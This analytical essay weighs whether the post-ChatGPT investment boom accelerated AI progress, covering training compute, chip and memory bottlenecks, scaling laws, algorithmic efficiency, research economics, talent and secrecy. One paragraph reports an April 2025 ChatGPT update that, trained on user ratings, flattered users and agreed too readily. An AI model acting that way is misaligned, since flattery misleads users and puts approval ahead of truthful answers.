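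The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth was already fast before that boom-era construction. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months. The two measures are not identical, and the difference between seven and nine months is too small to be strong evidence that growth sped up.

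### Did the largest training runs grow any faster?

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Its later analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, used three times as much data and found growth of 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, and 4.4 times a year after February 2022. But the 90% confidence interval for the later period is 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to rule out that growth slowed sharply or more than doubled its pace.

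Epoch AI also tested whether a sudden jump, an abrupt acceleration or a smoothly rising growth rate fits the record better than steady exponential growth. For notable models, none of them reliably did. For language models, one fit placed a jump in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. This is weak evidence of a boom effect, because the fit was worse than steady growth on Epoch AI's main criterion and the plausible dates for the jump ran from January 2018 to November 2023. The clearest change was a slowdown after 2018, when compute growth among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release fell to about 4.2 times a year.

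A simpler check starts from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the training compute of the largest models had grown four to five times a year since then, the largest model in December 2023 would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google unveiled Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 also fits this trend, but it is not evidence of the boom's effect because OpenAI finished training it before the boom began.

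Data from after May 2024 matter more because the new chips were in use by then. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run it knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is ten times the total for Gemini Ultra, from nineteen months earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year. Developers now disclose so little that larger runs may have gone unrecorded, but the known runs still follow the pre-2022 trend.

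The supply of AI chips, in contrast, surged in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the added computing power did not go into record training runs. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest ran smaller developers' models, the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, and software for fields such as biology and robotics.

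### Who would have paid for the trend

Although growth in training compute did not speed up, the boom may still have mattered, because growth might have slowed without it. Training compute grows mostly because developers spend more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that pays $10 million for a training run must pay about $800 million for one five years later to stay on the trend.

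Better chips alone could not have kept up the pace. They become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a fixed budget buys 2.2 times as much compute after three years, while the trend requires 64 to 125 times as much. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs. But developers are unlikely to continue a run much beyond a year, since newer chips and methods would overtake it.

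Somebody therefore had to keep multiplying the budget, and before November 2022 it was unclear who would. Cotra and the superforecasters made very different spending forecasts, and both were guessing how much money companies would risk on a technology that had few paying customers until ChatGPT attracted them.

The cloud companies' budgets before ChatGPT's release give some idea of when AI development would have run short of money without the boom. These companies were investing $51 billion a quarter, or about $200 billion a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, or 2.5% of that annual total, and Microsoft was already backing OpenAI before the boom. A rich sponsor could therefore have paid for the models of 2024 as a speculative bet. But if OpenAI devotes half of its planned $50 billion for 2026 to R&D, it will spend an eighth of the pre-release total, and several other laboratories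 have similar ambitions. Shareholders would hardly have accepted spending on this scale without revenue in sight.

So the boom probably did little to increase the size of training runs up to 2024, but has become steadily more important to them since. The comparison is rough because it sets rental payments against construction costs. It also ignores that chips would have been cheaper if fewer companies had wanted them, so a smaller budget would have bought more computing power than these prices suggest.

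### Research, training and serving users

The final training run uses a small part of a laboratory's computing power. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending by combining reports of the company's total computing expenses with its own estimates of the cost of training each model OpenAI published between April 2024 and March 2025. The training estimates covered only the runs that produced the released versions, which took about 10% of the $5 billion spent on R&D computing. OpenAI used the rest for smaller trial runs, generating training data and research that may not have led to any product. Extra money therefore pays mostly for experiments, and a chart of the largest training runs doesn't show most of its effect.

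Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference (serving users) in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024. The spending figures are reasonably consistent with this estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing in 2025, a little over half of the reported $16 billion.

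These numbers lend some support to the view that popularity slows research. On any given day a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, and those serving customers can't run experiments. Commercial pressure can also cut training short. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have scaled up the later stages of GPT-5's training but likely chose not to use the extra time and compute because of market pressure. Even so, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, when experiments are included.

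Over a year or more, though, customers' payments help to increase the number of chips. OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Its researchers got considerably more computing power, even though their share of the total fell. Even if the company had used every chip for R&D in 2024, which the evidence contradicts, half of the 2025 total would still be more than twice as much. The calculation is crude, because the shares are for whole years and the chip counts are for year-ends, but the margin is wide.

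In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had operating losses of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so customers covered around 96% of its operating costs, including research. Revenue was also well above its computing and infrastructure bill of about $19 billion. A year earlier, revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter, far too little to support spending on this scale. The case that customers fund the computing is therefore strong for Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI depends more on investors, whose willingness to pay depends in turn on customers.

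Laboratories are also learning to serve users with fewer chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Growing demand may use up the saving. Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2026, four times as many as a year before, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

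### When more money buys higher prices

Revenue from customers can fund more research only if manufacturers can make more chips. A modern AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data, through a process called advanced packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers, used more than 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI.

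Phone and computer makers also use advanced logic, so an AI company that needs more can outbid them. This raises the price, but it also increases the number of AI chips, even if no factory expands. AI companies already take nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), however, so a higher bid only moves memory from one AI company to another until manufacturers open new production lines.

The scarcest component has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and the shortage eased within the year. HBM became the bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, the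 Korean company SK Hynix, but these would increase output only after a delay.

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that reflects more memory per chip rather than higher prices. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200.

As computing grew scarce, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in early 2026, so a fixed budget bought about 23% less computing. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The higher prices then added to Anthropic's own costs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and it named them as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Including deals signed after the quarter ended, its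 purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Rijo reports that they extend over the next two decades.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. Better chips only partly offset the growing need for power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while its power capacity tripled each time. A large site also needs a grid connection, and the utility may have to build lines and substations and find enough generating capacity to supply it. A cloud company that outbids its rivals for chips still has to wait for this work before it can use them. Construction delays can also leave money unspent. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its investment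 plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

The supply of computing power was still growing quickly in late 2026. The manufacturer Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter as in the second. The leading laboratories could also take a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years.

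From then on, training runs could grow hardly any faster than the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's AI investment would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed level, the stock of chips would still grow for years, but much more slowly than training runs have grown since 2010.

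## How more computing power brings capabilities forward

More chips can bring advanced AI closer because models improve when developers use more compute. But to keep getting roughly the same improvement, a developer has to multiply its compute by the same factor each time. Better methods also let developers achieve more with the same compute, but it is unclear how many of these methods they would have found, or could have used, with fewer chips.

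### Why each step costs a multiple

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to many training runs, for how the avoidable part shrinks as compute grows:

avoidable loss ∝ (training compute)^(−*a*)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent *a* of 0.093, measured on small models. It also cites a value of 0.154 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different training text. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes between 19% and 30% of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left. If the first increase raises a developer's spending from $1 million to $10 million, the second raises it to $100 million.

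Users care about how well a model performs tasks rather than its loss, and a single benchmark is a poor guide to how the two are related. A weak model gets almost every question wrong and a strong one gets almost every question right, so the score rises steeply only in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 1,324 scores to estimate the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

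Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though they did not build compute into the scale. They measured the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

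In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) looked for the same pattern in time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They compared smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated some of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same amount. The gains shrank somewhat at the top of the range, though less so after a correction for how the developers had divided compute between model size and training text. The researchers do not consider the result decisive because it covers only two families.

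### Effective compute and a worked example

Because capability follows the logarithm of compute, it helps to express growth in effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) in orders of magnitude, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

yearly gain in effective compute = log₁₀(compute growth) + log₁₀(efficiency growth)

As an illustration, not an estimate of the boom's effect, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, about the recent pace for frontier models, and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. If compute instead grew only 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still tripled, the gain would be 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88 orders of magnitude a year.

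After four years the faster world has gained 4.7 orders of magnitude and the slower one 3.5. At its own pace, the slower world needs another 1.4 years to reach 4.7. The delay keeps growing, and after eight years it is 2.8 years.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions about efficiency:

| Efficiency growth a year | Yearly gain, faster world | Yearly gain, slower world | Delay after four years |
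|---|---|---|---|
| 3× in both worlds | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.4 years |
| 3× in the faster world, 1.9× in the slower | 1.18 | 0.67 | 3 years |
| 6× in both worlds | 1.48 | 1.18 | 1 year |

In the middle row, efficiency growth falls in the same proportion as compute growth. Halving the yearly multiple for compute from 5 to 2.5 cuts its growth from 0.70 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, or by 43%. The same cut takes efficiency growth from 0.48 to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, which is 1.9-fold a year.

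Rapid efficiency growth makes chips matter less if it would have happened regardless of chip supply. But if that growth depends on chips, a shortage slows progress both directly and by slowing efficiency gains.

### How fast methods improve

Most estimates of efficiency growth come from comparing released models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a statistical model to data on past releases. Ho and colleagues derive an estimate from their capability data, and Whitfill and colleagues from their time-horizon data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead starts from the price of running models at a given level of performance and removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

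Experiments are rarer. Researchers trained small models for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), using public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects many earlier estimates, and its author, Anson Ho, adds a best guess that includes fine-tuning and other training after pretraining.

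| Source | Evidence | Efficiency growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Experiments with small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Released models | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running models | 3× | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
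| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach each level | 60× | – |

The ranges are so wide partly because a small error in the scaling slope causes a large error in the estimated efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.3 units of capability a year beyond what extra compute explained. To convert that into an efficiency gain, they had to estimate how much more compute would have produced the same improvement. The slope from Llama 2 gives a fourfold increase, while the flatter slope from Llama 3.1, where compute seemed to help less, gives a twentyfold increase.

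Similar figures in the table don't necessarily confirm each other either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that estimates of around three- or fourfold improvement a year measure different things. For example, better software for serving users can lower the price of running a model without reducing the compute needed to train it.

Estimates of catch-up, such as MIRI's, also concern a different question from the one in the worked example. A follower can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so such a gain doesn't show how much further the leading developer could go with the same chips.

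Algorithms were becoming more efficient long before the boom. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, which Gundlach and colleagues date to 2012–2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. An estimate of what would have happened without the boom should therefore assume that methods kept improving, though perhaps more slowly.

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth affects the delay less than readers might expect from the table. In the worked example, the slower world would be 1.4 years behind after four years if efficiency grew threefold a year in both worlds, and about ten months behind if it grew tenfold. Making efficiency depend on compute had a larger effect, raising the delay from 1.4 years to three.

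### How methods depend on chips

Researchers find and test new methods by running experiments, which used most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024. Small experiments are not enough because many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 (quoted by Epoch AI). A laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, and may adopt some that fail when it trains a large model.

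Some methods also work better the more compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In contrast, reverting the Transformer's main components to earlier versions barely changed how it scaled.

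They then extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, compared with only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a correction by Hoffmann and colleagues to an earlier scaling law together accounted for 88% of the larger gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The earlier law had led developers to spend too much of their extra compute on bigger models and too little on more text.

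Both changes predate ChatGPT's release. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers have been getting more out of a few old methods by training larger models, and this accounts for much of what looks like a steady flow of new methods. Efficiency growth would then slow whenever compute growth did, as in the middle row of the worked example.

The evidence is only suggestive. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also used the historical record to test whether newer methods scale better, and found a negligible effect. But compute grew as methods improved over that period, so their effects are hard to separate without experiments.

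Improving training text may depend less on scale, because developers can test many ways of filtering it on small models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. But the largest runs in those experiments used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and filtering may help small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text.

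With fewer chips, researchers would also have worked on different problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If compute had been scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university laboratories already do. A slowdown in compute would therefore probably still reduce efficiency growth, but by less than the middle row assumes.

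### Why ten times the money does not buy ten times the progress

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation for how much output a given set of inputs yields. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats computers as capital, like the machines in a factory, and researchers as labour. Whitfill and colleagues add the existing stock of ideas, in a version that economists have used since the 1990s:

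yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × (*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α)^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which represents the stock of ideas. *E* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers relative to compute.

The other two exponents determine how quickly returns diminish. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling all research effort only doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

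Suppose a laboratory's budget rises to ten times what it would have been and stays there, and the laboratory spends the extra money on chips while keeping the same researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests setting α at one third. Total research effort then rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. With λ at 0.5, the rate of discovery only about doubles.

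Even the doubling is temporary, because a larger stock of ideas makes further gains harder. Efficiency growth gradually returns to its old pace, but efficiency remains higher than it would have been. How much higher depends on λ divided by β. Cunningham and colleagues put this ratio at about 1, since efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. With that ratio, efficiency ends up 4.6 times higher, a gain of 0.67 orders of magnitude.

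The laboratory can also make its final training runs ten times larger, which adds one order of magnitude and brings the total gain to 1.67. At the worked example's rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, ten times the money buys about 17 months of progress. If the laboratory could also employ ten times as many equally good researchers, the total would be 20 months. Rising chip prices would reduce either figure.

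The 17 months are a one-time gain, because the budget in this example grows at its old rate after the initial jump. The laboratory would gain more time every year only if its budget kept growing faster than that. If the budget later grew more slowly than the old rate, the laboratory would eventually lose the time it had gained.

Multiplying *E* by *L* assumes, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) does, that chips and researchers can partly replace each other. Nobody knows how far they can. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, research compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, neither can replace the other at all. Under the second model, a laboratory would gain little from ten times the chips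 if its staff stayed the same, or from more staff if it was short of chips.

The production function also helps to choose between the rows of the worked example. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that experimental compute is the only input that limits discovery, so α is zero. Efficiency growth is then proportional to compute growth once growth has settled, which gives the three-year delay. If researchers instead have a weight of one third and their number triples every year in both worlds, the delay is about two and a half years. The delay would be longer if the slower world also hired fewer researchers.

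### Where the formula fails

The formula works best for pre-training. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the gain is equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute.

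Such a gain counts as efficiency in the formula, although part of the compute has only moved from training to inference. A reasoning model uses much more compute for each answer, and a user who pays for more compute can get better results from the same model. Training compute alone therefore no longer determines what a system can do.

Counting only pre-training compute can hide progress altogether. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. If so, the pre-training compute behind these models did not grow in that time. Developers publish so little about the compute they use for later training that nobody can estimate its efficiency with confidence.

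Another weakness is that the formula has no term for data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. But most of the public text collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments are drawn from the same archive of web pages. Better filtering improves a collection but also shrinks it, and training dozens of times on a small collection gives worse results than training on a larger one of lower average quality.

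Money can ease the data shortage to some extent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Models can also generate text for training other models, though the Dwarkesh Podcast researchers did not test how well this works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that if AI speeds up its own development, a lack of data would slow the acceleration but not stop it. If that conclusion is wrong, extra compute will improve capabilities less than it has so far.

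Changes of method are the hardest thing to allow for, because a scaling law describes only the method that researchers fitted it to. Someone who extrapolated from LSTMs would have badly underestimated what 10²² FLOP could achieve, since Transformers improve faster with scale. A future method could improve even faster, and it might look unremarkable until somebody paid for a large enough trial.

Efficiency measures do not capture new capabilities. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that researchers can compare the computing power needed for a result only after someone has achieved it. Before that, existing methods may need an astronomical amount, so the work that first makes a capability possible can be a far larger gain than the 44-fold gain that researchers measured afterwards.

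## Researchers, competition and public attention

Besides changing the supply of chips, the boom drew people into AI research, gave their employers reasons to keep results secret, and turned AI from a specialist subject into a political issue. Some of these changes speed up research and others slow it down, and most are harder to measure than computing power.

### More researchers, at higher pay

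Submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose from about 10,000 in 2022 to more than 21,000 in 2025. Submissions had grown even faster before the boom, from about 3,200 in 2017 to about 9,500 in 2020. Growth then nearly stopped for two years, so ChatGPT may have helped restart it. But submissions are an imperfect measure of how many people do research, partly because chatbots now help people write papers.

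New researchers also take time to train. A student who chose AI because of ChatGPT and began a doctorate in autumn 2023 will typically finish in 2028 or later. Companies can retrain physicists and software engineers much faster, but the people they want most have already managed large training runs. Only a handful of laboratories offered that experience before 2023, so higher pay cannot quickly increase the number of people who have it.

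Employers have therefore competed to hire the same people. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A move from OpenAI to Meta doesn't increase the total number of AI researchers. It speeds up research overall only if the researcher gets more done at Meta than they would have at OpenAI, for example because they have more chips to work with.

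Economists noticed this problem long before the boom. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to study what happens when the government spends more on research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds little to higher pay, so much of the extra money raises wages rather than the amount of research. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

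The loss is probably smaller in AI, because salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million a year, including $300 million on salaries, and competition for staff doubles their pay. Its budget rises by a third, to $1.2 billion, but it gets no more research done. If it had spent the extra $300 million on chips, it could have run many more experiments. AI companies can also recruit from neighbouring fields more easily than a defence contractor in the 1990s could find another aeronautical engineer.

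Goolsbee also found that government money raised wages at firms that received none of it, which crowded out some of their research. The equivalent of those firms in AI is a university group or small company that can no longer afford its best people. Whether losing them delays AI depends on what they would have worked on had they stayed.

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that bar some staff of Google's AI laboratory from joining a rival for months after they leave. Some senior researchers must wait a full year, on full pay. Because experienced people are scarce, each year they spend not working is a direct loss to the field.

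Even a real increase in the number of researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, because teams duplicate one another's work. In the previous section's production function, with a weight of one third on researchers and a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of equally good researchers while the supply of chips stays the same raises the rate of discovery by only about 12%. The extra people have therefore probably sped up research a little so far, and their effect should grow as the students of 2023 finish their training.

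### How rivals copy each other

Competition gives a company a reason to release a finished model sooner. An earlier release lets competitors start learning from the model sooner, but it doesn't change when the capability was developed.

AI developers can learn a great deal from competitors' models. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, Bertin Martens (2025) explains that DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning a model on 800,000 worked examples, each with a question and the logical steps to the answer. The examples came from DeepSeek's own earlier model and from others, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and probably OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without showing how it worked, and R1 appeared a little over four months later. In February 2025 another team fine-tuned a reasoning model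 on only 1,000 such examples.

Copying mostly helps followers catch up. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects and at lower cost, but he did not think it had broken the trend in efficiency. As Martens summarises his estimate, DeepSeek cut training costs eightfold, but its models were still behind the best by a factor of two, which leaves a fourfold gain in efficiency. That is roughly in line with the trend. How much a small model can learn from a large one also seems to be limited, because a teacher model that is too far ahead of its student produces a worse student.

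Followers can still push the leader to do research faster. If a rival can match a new model in four months, the leader can charge a premium for only that long before it needs a better one. But copying also makes it harder to recover the cost of a new model, and Martens expects tighter margins for AI companies as a result. A developer that expects to be copied might spend less on new models. So far there is no sign of that in the spending figures, which kept rising steeply after R1. The incentive to stay ahead has evidently been stronger than the fear of being copied, at least while investors have been willing to pay.

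### Secrecy and the pull of products

The large laboratories behind the boom relied on research that others had published. Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3. OpenAI also published how it made GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind has since become more secretive too. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes a *Financial Times* report, DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten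 AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Iris.ai is a start-up that would benefit from free access to Google's research, but that does not make its CEO's complaint wrong.

The embargo would delay outsiders most when ideas build on each other. If four advances each depended on the one before, and outsiders had to wait six months for each, the last would reach them two years late. Secrecy rarely works that well, though. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and outsiders can infer some of a developer's methods from a released model. Non-compete contracts slow the spread of ideas through job changes, which may be part of their purpose.

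Secrecy also makes researchers repeat work. OpenAI already knew how to train a reasoning model in 2024, and DeepSeek had to work it out again. DeepSeek then published its method, so secrecy delayed the spread of this major idea by less than half a year. Smaller improvements may stay hidden much longer because a finished model reveals less about them, and nobody outside the laboratories can count them.

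Effort has moved from research to products as well. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a quote from the same newspaper report, in which a former DeepMind researcher said the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out". Slashdot's extract connects the change with ChatGPT, since Google's investors worried that the company had lost its early lead to OpenAI. Engineers who are making a chatbot faster or cheaper are not looking for a breakthrough like the Transformer. But revenue from chatbots helps fund research, and cheaper inference also lowers the cost of experiments.

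Some of this secrecy would have come without the boom. Once large models became valuable, their owners had a reason to protect them, and OpenAI had never released GPT-3's parameters. ChatGPT probably made the secrecy start sooner and become more severe.

### What users add to training

A chatbot with a billion users gives its developer data that would be hard to buy. The conversations contain the requests people really make, which differ from the ones a test designer imagines. Users also react to the answers by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, rephrasing the question or pointing out a mistake. A developer can use these reactions as extra data for RLHF, the tuning method behind ChatGPT.

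Coding sessions can be more informative because the results are easier to check. A program runs or fails, and the programmer keeps the suggested change or deletes it. Each session can therefore provide a task, an attempt and an indication of whether the attempt worked, which reinforcement learning needs. AI companies can't train on all of this data, because they usually promise business customers not to use theirs without permission.

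The coding company Cursor has published some of the clearest evidence that such data help. In September 2025 it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people had accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model became more useful, but on a narrow task where users immediately accept or reject each suggestion, and the result does not show that it could do anything new.

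User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can make a model less reliable.

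DeepSeek's success is evidence against a large role for user data. Its R1 model ranked among the top five on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, even though DeepSeek had far fewer users than ChatGPT when it trained R1. Martens notes that worked examples of reasoning have replaced human feedback in part of training. But if DeepSeek did learn from the answers of OpenAI's o1, it may have benefited indirectly from some of what OpenAI had learned from its users.

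Data from ChatGPT helped OpenAI reduce GPT-4's false statements, but RLHF did not improve its exam results. Cursor's experience was similar. Users seem to have made AI more convenient and somewhat more dependable, but there is little evidence that they have made wholly new capabilities arrive sooner.

### Did language models crowd out something better?

The most serious argument that the boom has delayed advanced AI comes from François Chollet, who designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known set of puzzles. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He argued that the company had caused labs to stop publishing frontier research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and people away from everything else.

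Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his view, a language model is a huge curve fitted to data. It can answer questions that resemble its training examples, but it struggles with real novelty. Another approach, program synthesis, needs only one or two examples and searches for a short program that explains them. But there are so many possible programs that the search soon becomes impractical. Chollet wanted to combine the two by using a neural network to suggest where to search.

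He thought that this combination was the hard part of building AGI and that hardly anyone was working on it. He said that AI had a thousandth as many people in 2015 or 2016 and progressed faster then because they explored more directions. The thousandfold figure is surely an exaggeration, since NeurIPS submissions grew only roughly sixfold, from about 2,500 in 2016 to under 16,000 in 2024.

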